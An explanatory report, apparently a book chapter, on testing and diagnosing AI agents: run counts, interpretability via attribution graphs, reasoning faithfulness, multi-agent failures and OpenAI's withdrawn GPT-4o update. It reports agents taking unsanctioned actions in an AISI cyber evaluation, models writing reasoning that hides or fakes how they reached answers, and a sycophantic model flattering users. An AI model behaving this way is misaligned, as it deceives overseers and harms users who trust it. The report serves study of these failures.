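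Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero show how a small difference grows. The task was to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites, and both runs began with the same 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search", looked in a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check", searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and succeeded. The near-tie here changed what the agent read, whereas the one in the Feynman experiment changed the wording of a biography.

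Agents that operate office software show similar variation. On a 28-point task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one of a model's three runs scored zero, while another completed the stage in the business program ERPNext and then stalled. Results varied most on complex tasks involving several applications, because these tasks gave the runs more opportunities to diverge.

Ambiguous instructions may also cause an agent's results to vary between runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines this possibility separately from randomness and changes of plan. If a task has two reasonable readings and the marking program accepts only one, an agent may pass or fail depending on which reading it adopts.

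### How many runs a test needs

Deployers often need to know how frequently an agent does something unacceptable, such as sending a refund to the wrong customer. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs is 4.9 per cent. A tester who sees none in 300 runs can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. More generally, after $n$ runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about $3/n$.

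AISI's *Incident Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, records unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation. If every run had carried the same independent risk, a test of ten runs would have missed the behaviour about 42 per cent of the time:

$$\left(\frac{112}{122}\right)^{10} \approx 0.425$$

However, the evaluation covered seven models, and nine of the ten runs that showed the behaviour came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs. At that rate, a ten-run test would have missed the behaviour about 10 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed it in one of 35 runs, so a ten-run test of that model would have missed it about 75 per cent of the time. These figures are approximate because the runs were not fully independent, as later agents reused material that an earlier one had left behind.

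Detecting a small fall in quality requires many more runs, because the scores before and after are both uncertain. If the success rate falls from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when nothing has changed, counting both apparent improvements and declines. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real fall, at 80 per cent.

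| What the tester wants to establish | Independent runs needed |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 5%, with no failures seen | 60 |
| Failure rate below 1%, with no failures seen | 300 |
| Failure rate below 0.1%, with no failures seen | 3,000 |
| A fall from 80% to 70% | 290 for each version |
| A fall from 80% to 77% | 2,900 for each version |
| A fall from 80% to 79% | 25,600 for each version |

In 2024, one τ-bench retail run with gpt-4o cost about $0.61, including the simulated customer. At that price, distinguishing an 80 per cent success rate from a 77 per cent one would cost about $3,500. A large provider could easily afford this, but a small deployer might struggle to repeat it for every product after every update.

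A shared fault can therefore go unnoticed. Suppose a provider's update lowers the success rate from 80 to 77 per cent in every product that uses its model. A deployer that ran 100 tests before the update and 100 after it would detect the fall less than 10 per cent of the time. Thirty such deployers would together have enough results to detect it if their tests were comparable, but they have no routine way to pool those results. The update would still cause 30,000 extra failures in every million tasks. Non-determinism makes such a fault hard to detect, and dependence on one provider spreads it across many products. Providers can run much larger tests, but their evaluations have also missed regressions, including at Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 and before OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

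### Running the same tasks again

The calculations above assume a new, unrelated task for every run. Benchmarks use a fixed set of tasks, which makes it easier to compare two versions but harder to predict how either will perform on new requests.

In a paired design, two versions of an agent attempt the same tasks, and the tester compares their results on each one. A task that both versions solve, or both fail, does not show which is better. McNemar's test, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* applies to repeated runs, therefore counts only the tasks that one version solved and the other failed.

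Suppose an update lowers the steady agent's average from 80 to 77 per cent, with 4 per cent of all tasks going from solved to failed and 1 per cent from failed to solved. A paired design, which runs each task once per version, would need about 430 tasks for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. The erratic agent would still need about 2,900, because pairing removes the differences in difficulty between tasks but not the variation between an unchanged agent's runs on the same task.

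Reusing the same tasks somewhat reduces the number of attempts needed to detect an improvement in SWE-bench agents. Assuming a typical spread of scores, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the full benchmark for each agent, or 4,500 attempts at individual tasks. If every attempt used a new task, detecting a rise from 34 to 36 per cent would take about 8,900 attempts. Detecting a 1-point improvement on the fixed tasks takes 36 full runs.

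Deployers, however, mainly care about requests that customers have not made yet. For that purpose, running 30 tasks ten times each is less informative than running 300 different tasks. With the steady agent, the last nine runs of each task add nothing, so 300 successful runs would support only the same conclusion as 30, that the agent fails on less than about 10 per cent of tasks.

The number of independent runs that repeated tasks are worth, as evidence about the average on new tasks, is roughly

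$$\frac{N m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $m$ is the number of runs of each, and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 for the erratic agent and 1 for the steady one. At 0.5, running 30 tasks ten times is worth about 55 independent runs. Bjarnason and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mustahsan and colleagues that proposed this measure for agent evaluations and found that stability varied with the complexity of the task and the capability of the model.

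If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that handles the request correctly will fail on every run. Yao and colleagues looked for such mistakes by running each retail task more than 40 times and inspecting those with few or no successes. A low success rate can suggest that a task is faulty, but someone still has to read the task to find out whether the agent or the answer key is at fault.

Testers can save money by concentrating runs where they are most informative. AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues an evaluation where results are uncertain and stops it where estimates are precise or stable enough. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests doing more runs where results vary or mistakes have greater consequences. It also recommends setting minimum acceptable results before testing, so that testers can't choose a pass mark to fit the scores.

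### The limits of testing, as engineers saw them in 1993

Engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure.

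Fixing faults during testing does not solve the problem, because the most frequent faults appear first and the rest become harder and harder to find. Butler and Finelli of NASA extrapolated from the fault records of six programs and estimated that the last fault engineers would need to remove would take 45,000 to 680,000 years of testing to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much a perfect test record proves. If a system has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and the tester has no other knowledge of its failure rate, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

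$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, its chance of running another 1,000 without one is one half, and its chance of running another 9,000 is one in ten. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would need a billion hours of testing without a failure.

A stronger claim needs evidence from outside the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered several kinds, including simple designs, mathematical proofs and a good record with similar products. They concluded that even combined, these could not show that complex software meets the most demanding requirements. Opacity makes such evidence scarcer for a language model, partly because engineers have no reliable way to judge whether a new model is similar enough to its predecessor for the predecessor's record to count as evidence.

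Test results also lose value when the system changes. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so only a long period without failures can restore confidence. An update to a hosted model creates the same problem. A deployer that doesn't know about the update will keep relying on tests of a model it no longer uses.

Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, maintained their basic message. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They also noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt may then be whether testers can trust the simulation and the program that marks the answers. The faulty airline tasks in τ-bench are a recent example of this problem.

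### Moderate reliability with checks

Few uses of language models require less than one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli classed anything worse than one failure per 1,000 hours as low reliability. An agent that completes one task an hour and fails on 1 per cent of them is well within that category, where a few hundred runs can provide useful evidence. Modest reliability can also improve on current practice. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gave the example of surgery, in which humans make errors fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients.

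Rabanser and colleagues accept that moderate reliability may be enough when a person reviews an agent's output before it takes effect, as programmers do with coding assistants. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10 per cent of tasks may be useful with such review, but if it issues refunds without review, each failure reaches a customer.

If an agent fails on 5 per cent of tasks and a check catches 90 per cent of the failures, 0.5 per cent of tasks end in an undetected failure. Testers can measure the check separately by giving it deliberately faulty outputs, so they don't have to wait for the agent to produce them. But planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, and the check may miss more failures on the tasks where the agent fails most often. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about backup programs. An input that makes one program fail is probably difficult, so another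 program is also more likely than usual to fail on it.

Ordinary software can enforce some rules without relying on a model's judgement. In τ-bench, the database tools reject a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. They do not enforce the airline's baggage allowance, so the agent has to work out how many bags to charge for and can get it wrong. Adding that rule to the booking software would replace an opaque and variable step with code that engineers can read and that gives the same result every time.

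## Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

Engineers can run a system repeatedly to see how often it fails, but to repair it they have to find the part responsible. Changing one thing at a time is hard inside a language model because its weights have no labels. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that makes some of a language model's internal steps readable.

### Building an attribution graph

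A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP layers process the information at each token, using large numbers of simple units called neurons. Neurons are hard to interpret directly because a typical neuron takes part in many unrelated computations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a more readable substitute for the MLP layers.

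The substitute consists of "features", units that often become active on one recognisable kind of text, such as mentions of Texas or numbers ending in 6. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the researchers used 30 million of them. Training minimised the following quantity, added up over all the layers:

$$\lVert \hat{y}_\ell - y_\ell \rVert^2 + \text{penalty for active features}$$

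Here $y_\ell$ is the output of the original MLP in layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}_\ell$ is the features' reconstruction of it. The first term makes the reconstruction accurate. The penalty keeps most features switched off, so only about 235 of the 30 million were active on an average token.

Replacing the MLP layers with the features gives a replacement model that behaves only roughly like the original. In a test on a smaller research model with 18 layers, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's for half of the prompts. The researchers had left out prompts with very easy continuations.

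To study a particular prompt, researchers build a more exact version for that prompt alone. It copies the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and adds a correction wherever the features' output differs from the original's. These corrections guarantee that it gives exactly the same output as the original, but it could still reach that output by a different route.

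An attribution graph is a diagram of the corrected version. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the likeliest next tokens. An arrow from node $s$ to node $t$ shows how much $s$ contributes to $t$:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the contributions to a feature simply add up, and a researcher can work backwards from an answer to whatever produced it.

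Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Software removes the least influential nodes, typically leaving a tenth of them, and the smaller graph explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour. The researchers then use examples of text that activate the remaining features to label them by hand, and group similar ones.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 contains parallel paths. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

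In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for this conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, including those for rough size and last digit.

The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method of adding developed separately as training adjusted the weights. If the answer had been wrong, an engineer who trusted the explanation would have looked for a mistake in the carrying, although the graph indicates that the model used a different method.

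### Testing a graph by intervention

A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

When researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became that of 9 + 9, which fits the idea of separate paths. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should give a last digit of 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph identified parts that mattered but did not predict exactly what changing them would do.

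Replacing a feature is a more demanding test than suppressing one, because researchers must predict a specific new answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and its graph includes an intermediate step for Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. The procedure holds part of the model at the altered values, which automatically produces certain effects on nearby features. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried an intervention at several depths and used the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, which don't follow automatically but may still be affected by the choice of depth.

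### The unexplained remainder

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, their findings capture only a small fraction of what the model does. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features' normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. In one example graph from the research model, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61 per cent of the influence on the answer back to the prompt. The rest came from error nodes, which have no inputs to trace.

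Error nodes can hide almost all of a model's computation when the prompt is unusual. In one test, the model refused a request for malware written with scrambled capitals and misspellings. The researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. This is a serious drawback for investigating failures, which often involve unusual inputs.

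The fixed attention patterns leave another gap in the graph. When asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model chose B. The graph traced this to a feature active on the text after "(B)", but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. If the model had picked the wrong year, the graph would have omitted the step an engineer needed to see.

Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this gap with a method that explains attention patterns and adds the explanations to the graphs. Other researchers have tried to make the models themselves easier to understand by training them with most weights set to zero, but this makes them less capable.

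The method requires access to a model's weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws attribution graphs for popular models with public weights. Researchers at several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs. A deployer that runs one of these models can therefore trace its answers, but one that pays for access to Claude has to rely on Anthropic to do it.

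Lindsey and colleagues worked on a model in commercial use, but they chose the prompts and usually had an idea of what they might find. They acknowledge that their tests of misleading reasoning do not reproduce the conditions of a harder audit, in which investigators have no strong expectation of what they will find. An engineer looking into a customer's complaint often has no such expectation either. A graph drawn on a correctly working research machine also would not reveal a fault in the serving stack, such as the compiler bug that affected Anthropic's answers in 2025, because such faults are not in the weights. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, says that developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

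### Whether written reasoning reveals the cause

A reasoning model writes out steps before its answer, and these steps can influence the answer, unlike an explanation requested afterwards. An investigator without access to the model's weights might therefore hope to find the cause of a mistake in these steps. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues used a graph of a model's computation to find a case where its written reasoning did not match how it reached its answer. The model was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five, and the user said they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed that it had divided the user's 4 by five. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one.

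Researchers can test faithfulness without a graph by adding a cue to a question. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a cue pointing to a particular option. If a model switched to that option, another model checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence. Merely repeating the cue did not count. The table gives the percentage of switched answers whose reasoning passed this check.

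| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours the option | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square marks the option, as it did the right answers in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument supports the option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| The conversation shows the model already choosing the option | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

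All the models did badly when the user replied, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" They changed their answers but almost never gave the user's doubt as the reason.

Non-determinism complicates these figures. Even at temperature zero, models switched answers about 1 to 5 per cent of the time because of random variation or small differences in the prompt. Chua and Evans therefore used cues with a larger effect, which mostly changed 10 to 30 per cent of the reasoning models' answers. But if a cue changes 10 per cent of answers and background variation changes 5 per cent, up to half of the switches may be unrelated to the cue. The true share should be smaller, because only random switches to the suggested option count. For those switches, it would be correct for the reasoning to omit the cue, but the test would count it as unfaithful.

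In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger test of this kind on 12 reasoning models with public weights. He asked them 498 questions with and without six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the wrong answer the hint suggested. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on model size.

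The results depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second grading method, which searched for telltale phrases and passed only unclear cases to a panel of models, found acknowledgements in 82.6 per cent of the same cases. For a hint that quoted a professor, the rate was 53.9 per cent with the judge and 97.3 per cent with the second method. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Young told the judge to accept only reasoning that depended on the hint. His rates are also not directly comparable with those of Chua and Evans, because the hints and grading differed.

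A deployer that stores only the final answers would lose much of the evidence that the models do provide. In a rougher keyword count, the models' reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of cases, but their final answers did so in only 28.6 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks, without using artificial planted hints. It looked for behaviour such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and supporting it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

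A model's written reasoning is more useful when it mentions a possible cause of a wrong answer. If the model writes that it is following a professor's opinion, an engineer can remove the opinion and see whether the answer changes. The engineer cannot rule the opinion out just because the reasoning never mentions it.

### Finding the mistake in a team of agents

When a system uses several agents, the first task is to find out which one went wrong. An agent may give a wrong figure to a second agent, which uses it correctly and passes the result to a third. The error may become visible only many steps after it occurred.

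*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks came from GAIA and a similar benchmark, AssistantBench. An algorithm assembled most of the systems for individual tasks. The exception was Magentic-One, a more refined team of five agents that includes a web browser, a file reader and an orchestrator that directs the others.

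The researchers called a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contained several such mistakes, they chose the earliest. Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs, noting the responsible agent and step, and discussing doubtful cases until they agreed. This took about 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per failure. Each expert was initially unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of the labels. The labels are careful judgements about what a correction would have done, which is weaker evidence than making the correction.

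Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the agent and the step using three methods. It read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly split the log in half and kept the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The percentages below are averages over both types of system, and over tests in which GPT-4o was and wasn't given the correct answer to the original task.

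| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

No method was best at finding both the agent and the decisive step. Reading the whole log helped GPT-4o pick the agent, but it then found the step less often than random guessing would have. The best method for finding the step was only slightly better than chance. On Magentic-One's longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

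Some near misses would still narrow an engineer's search. On Magentic-One's logs, reading the whole log at once came within five steps of the decisive mistake 43 per cent of the time. All three methods also correctly identified the web browser as the agent responsible for the most failures. A team may therefore be able to learn which agent to improve first from many diagnoses, even though it cannot trust any one of them.

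Better models did not clearly solve the problem. OpenAI's o1 found the correct step more often than GPT-4o but was worse at identifying the responsible agent when it read the whole log, and DeepSeek R1 was usually worse than GPT-4o. All three models are now old. Current ones may do considerably better, but they would still have to infer from a log what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

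### Why running the task again may not help

Correcting a suspected mistake and running the task again may not show whether the mistake caused the failure. If an agent normally succeeds on 80 per cent of attempts, the second run has an 80 per cent chance of success even if the correction does nothing. Tools add further variation because a website may have changed since the failure, or the first run may have altered a customer's record.

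Recording and replaying a run avoids this problem for everything outside the model. The deployer's software saves every prompt, model answer and tool result during the original run. The replay uses the saved answers instead of calling the model, so ordinary code receives the same inputs even if the provider's endpoint is not deterministic. Suppose an agent correctly wrote a refund as "1,250", but the payment software stopped reading at the comma and paid out 1. A replay would reproduce the error every time, and the engineer could test a fix without paying for model calls.

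A replay cannot show what the model would have done with a different input. Once an engineer corrects an early step, the saved answers that follow no longer fit. In a counterfactual rerun, the engineer instead restores the state just before the suspected mistake, corrects it and lets the agents continue live. Doing this many times, with and without the correction, gives an estimate of the correction's effect:

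$$\text{effect} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{corrected step}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{original step})$$

If the agents succeed in 10 per cent of reruns from the original step and 70 per cent from the corrected one, a dozen reruns of each would usually reveal the difference. If the correction only raises the rate from 60 to 70 per cent, detecting the difference would take about 350 reruns of each, according to the formula for comparing two success rates.

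Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a mistake is either decisive or not. With live agents, it is better to ask how much the mistake lowered the chance of success. A rerun can fail even after a good correction, because an agent makes a new mistake later. If either of two mistakes would have ruined the task on its own, correcting only one won't prevent the failure, so the engineer has to try correcting both.

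Besides a log, counterfactual reruns require the engineer to restore the files, databases and web pages that the agents were using, and to use the same version of the model. If the provider has retired or altered that version, the reruns show how a different model would behave from the same starting point. An organisation that runs its own model can avoid this by keeping a copy of the weights and the serving software. Complete recordings may also contain customers' personal data, so a deployer has to weigh their value for diagnosis against the risk of keeping them.

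### Are people and ordinary software easier to investigate?

Opacity is not unique to AI. Nobody can read an employee's brain, and no one person understands all the code in a large bank's payment system. Large programs can also fail unpredictably, for example when the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first. Organisations still manage to investigate mistakes by their staff and software.

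Many of their methods also work for language models, even without a readable account of what happens inside the system. Investigators can reconstruct a timeline from logs, compare failed cases with successful ones and change one thing at a time. A company can release a new version to a few customers first, which limits the damage and lets it compare those customers with everyone else.

Searching through past versions for the cause of a fault is less effective with a generative model than with an ordinary program. If a program worked last month and fails now, engineers can test the version halfway between, then keep halving the remaining range. With 1,000 small changes, they need about ten tests to find the one responsible, and can then read that change. A deployer can do the same with its own prompts and code. For a hosted model, it can test only the versions that the provider still offers,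 and each comparison may need hundreds of runs. Even a successful search may lead only to a retraining that changed billions of weights at once.

Interviews are also much less useful when a model gave the answer. An investigator can question a person who was there and compare their account with emails and other decisions, even though people misremember and invent reasons for what they did. A model asked about an earlier answer usually has only the text of the conversation, and Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition incorrectly even when asked immediately afterwards. A model's explanation may suggest what to test, but it should not be treated as proof of the cause.

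Models are easier to investigate than people in one respect. An engineer with a saved state can return the same model to the point of a mistake hundreds of times, which is impossible with a person. If the engineer also has the weights, they can switch off a single feature and see whether the answer changes.

However, a deployer without the weights or the server records may be able to do no more than replay the run exactly, which shows only that the model gave a wrong answer at step 12. If the fault lies with the provider, hundreds of other deployers may separately reach the same point, each assuming the mistake is isolated.

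## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

Providers have model weights and training records that their customers lack, but their own updates can still surprise them. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it narrowly as a tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. Under this definition, a model that gets the same fact wrong for everybody is incompetent rather than sycophantic. The April problem was broader, since OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly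 asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". A test that only checked whether a model accepts false facts would probably miss a reply like that.

### Release and withdrawal

The release took two days and reached all of ChatGPT's users by Friday 25 April. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and later admitted that it had included too little about it in the release notes. Users began complaining at once. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it edited the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every request, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

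OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback from users. The second, published on 2 May, described the training and release process in detail. Willison (2025), who had criticised the first as "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality.

### What changed in training

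To update GPT-4o, OpenAI first trains a base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, several reward signals score the responses, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals measure things such as correctness, safety, whether users like the response, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

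The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of a user, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In OpenAI's early assessment, the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory increased sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

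A simplified model of the training shows how harmless-looking changes can add up to a large one. Training of this kind often maximises the reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting version. The ideal solution gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the probability

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the total reward and $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure, which determines how strongly training favours high rewards. The formula resembles the softmax used to choose tokens, with $\beta$ in place of $1/T$.

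Suppose the model can give only a candid reply or a flattering one, the starting model is equally likely to give either, and $\beta$ is 5. The candid reply initially receives 1.0 more reward, and each of two training changes reduces that lead by 0.6.

| Training | Candid reply's lead in reward | Chance of the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 1.0 | 0.7% |
| Either change alone | 0.4 | 12% |
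| Both changes | −0.2 | 73% |

Either change alone increases flattery by about 11 percentage points, but the two together increase it by 72. Although the reductions in reward are additive, their effect on behaviour grows sharply once the lead is nearly gone.

These numbers are invented. OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals, and neither of its accounts measures how much each change contributed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports a simpler explanation from OpenAI employees, that the training had put too much weight on conversations that users liked. That may have been the largest of several causes acting together, or enough on its own. To find out, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with one change removed at a time and compare the results.

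### Why the favourable numbers won

OpenAI's engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. The results of these offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts before customers see it, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to small groups of users and comparing their reactions. A version known internally as HH performed best. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

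Staff who specialise in ChatGPT's tone also talked to each candidate at length, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of these staff thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between several favourable measurements and an impression that nobody had quantified. It released HH because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The favourable A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had added thumbs-up ratings to the training and also used them among the measures in the tests. A model trained to please users in the moment should do well in a trial that measures whether it pleased them. A larger trial can reveal a regression that testers missed because they ran too few tasks, but it would not have revealed this one, because it would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

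None of the evaluations OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The lack of a sycophancy test is hard to excuse, since OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that models should avoid sycophancy, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

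Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the *New York Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI already had the warning, and a test would have given it more weight.

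### Opacity, a missing test and a huge audience

Opacity made the failure hard to predict because nobody could inspect the new weights and see that the model would praise bad ideas. OpenAI could discover only the behaviour that its tests or staff looked for. Testing each change separately was not enough either, and ten optional changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, more than any company would train and test. But OpenAI did test the combination it released, and a good sycophancy test at that stage could have revealed the problem without any understanding of the weights.

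The direction of the effect was also foreseeable. A researcher had warned in 2021 that models might learn to pursue human approval at the expense of everything else, and OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But the engineers could not foresee how strong the effect would be once they had combined the changes. The missing test is therefore more to blame than opacity, although opacity made the test so necessary.

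Non-determinism played a small part. Because ChatGPT's answers vary, one gushing reply is weak evidence of a change in the model, which may have made the testers' impression easier to dismiss. But the average reply had become flattering enough for ordinary users to notice within hours, and a deterministic version of the same model would have flattered them too.

OpenAI made the update the default in ChatGPT, so the product's 500 million weekly users received it without choosing it. OpenAI's two accounts of the incident cover the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, not the endpoints that deployers pay for. The case is therefore a failure of one company's product more than a systemic failure across organisations.

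### One switch for everyone

OpenAI's central control of the model spread the fault but also let the company remove it quickly. Users did not have to install anything, and OpenAI completed most of the withdrawal within five days of the first release. If OpenAI had published the weights for download, it could have issued a corrected model, but it could not have recalled the copies already running on other people's machines.

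A rollback does not remove a flaw that the earlier version shares. OpenAI restored a March update, known internally as GG, which it described as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. It also adjusted GG's system prompt, though it later noted that such edits affect a model less than retraining does.

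ChatGPT therefore kept a partly sycophantic default until GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. The *New York Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The withdrawn update was live for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases. The count also doesn't show how many of the crises were caused or worsened by flattery.

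The switch to GPT-5 exposed the opposite problem with central control. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that many users had become attached to GPT-4o and complained that they had lost that rapport with the new model. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, who still have more protection from sudden changes. When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026, paying users could keep its predecessor for three months, while free users had to switch, according to CIO and Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5*.

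### What OpenAI promised and what it did

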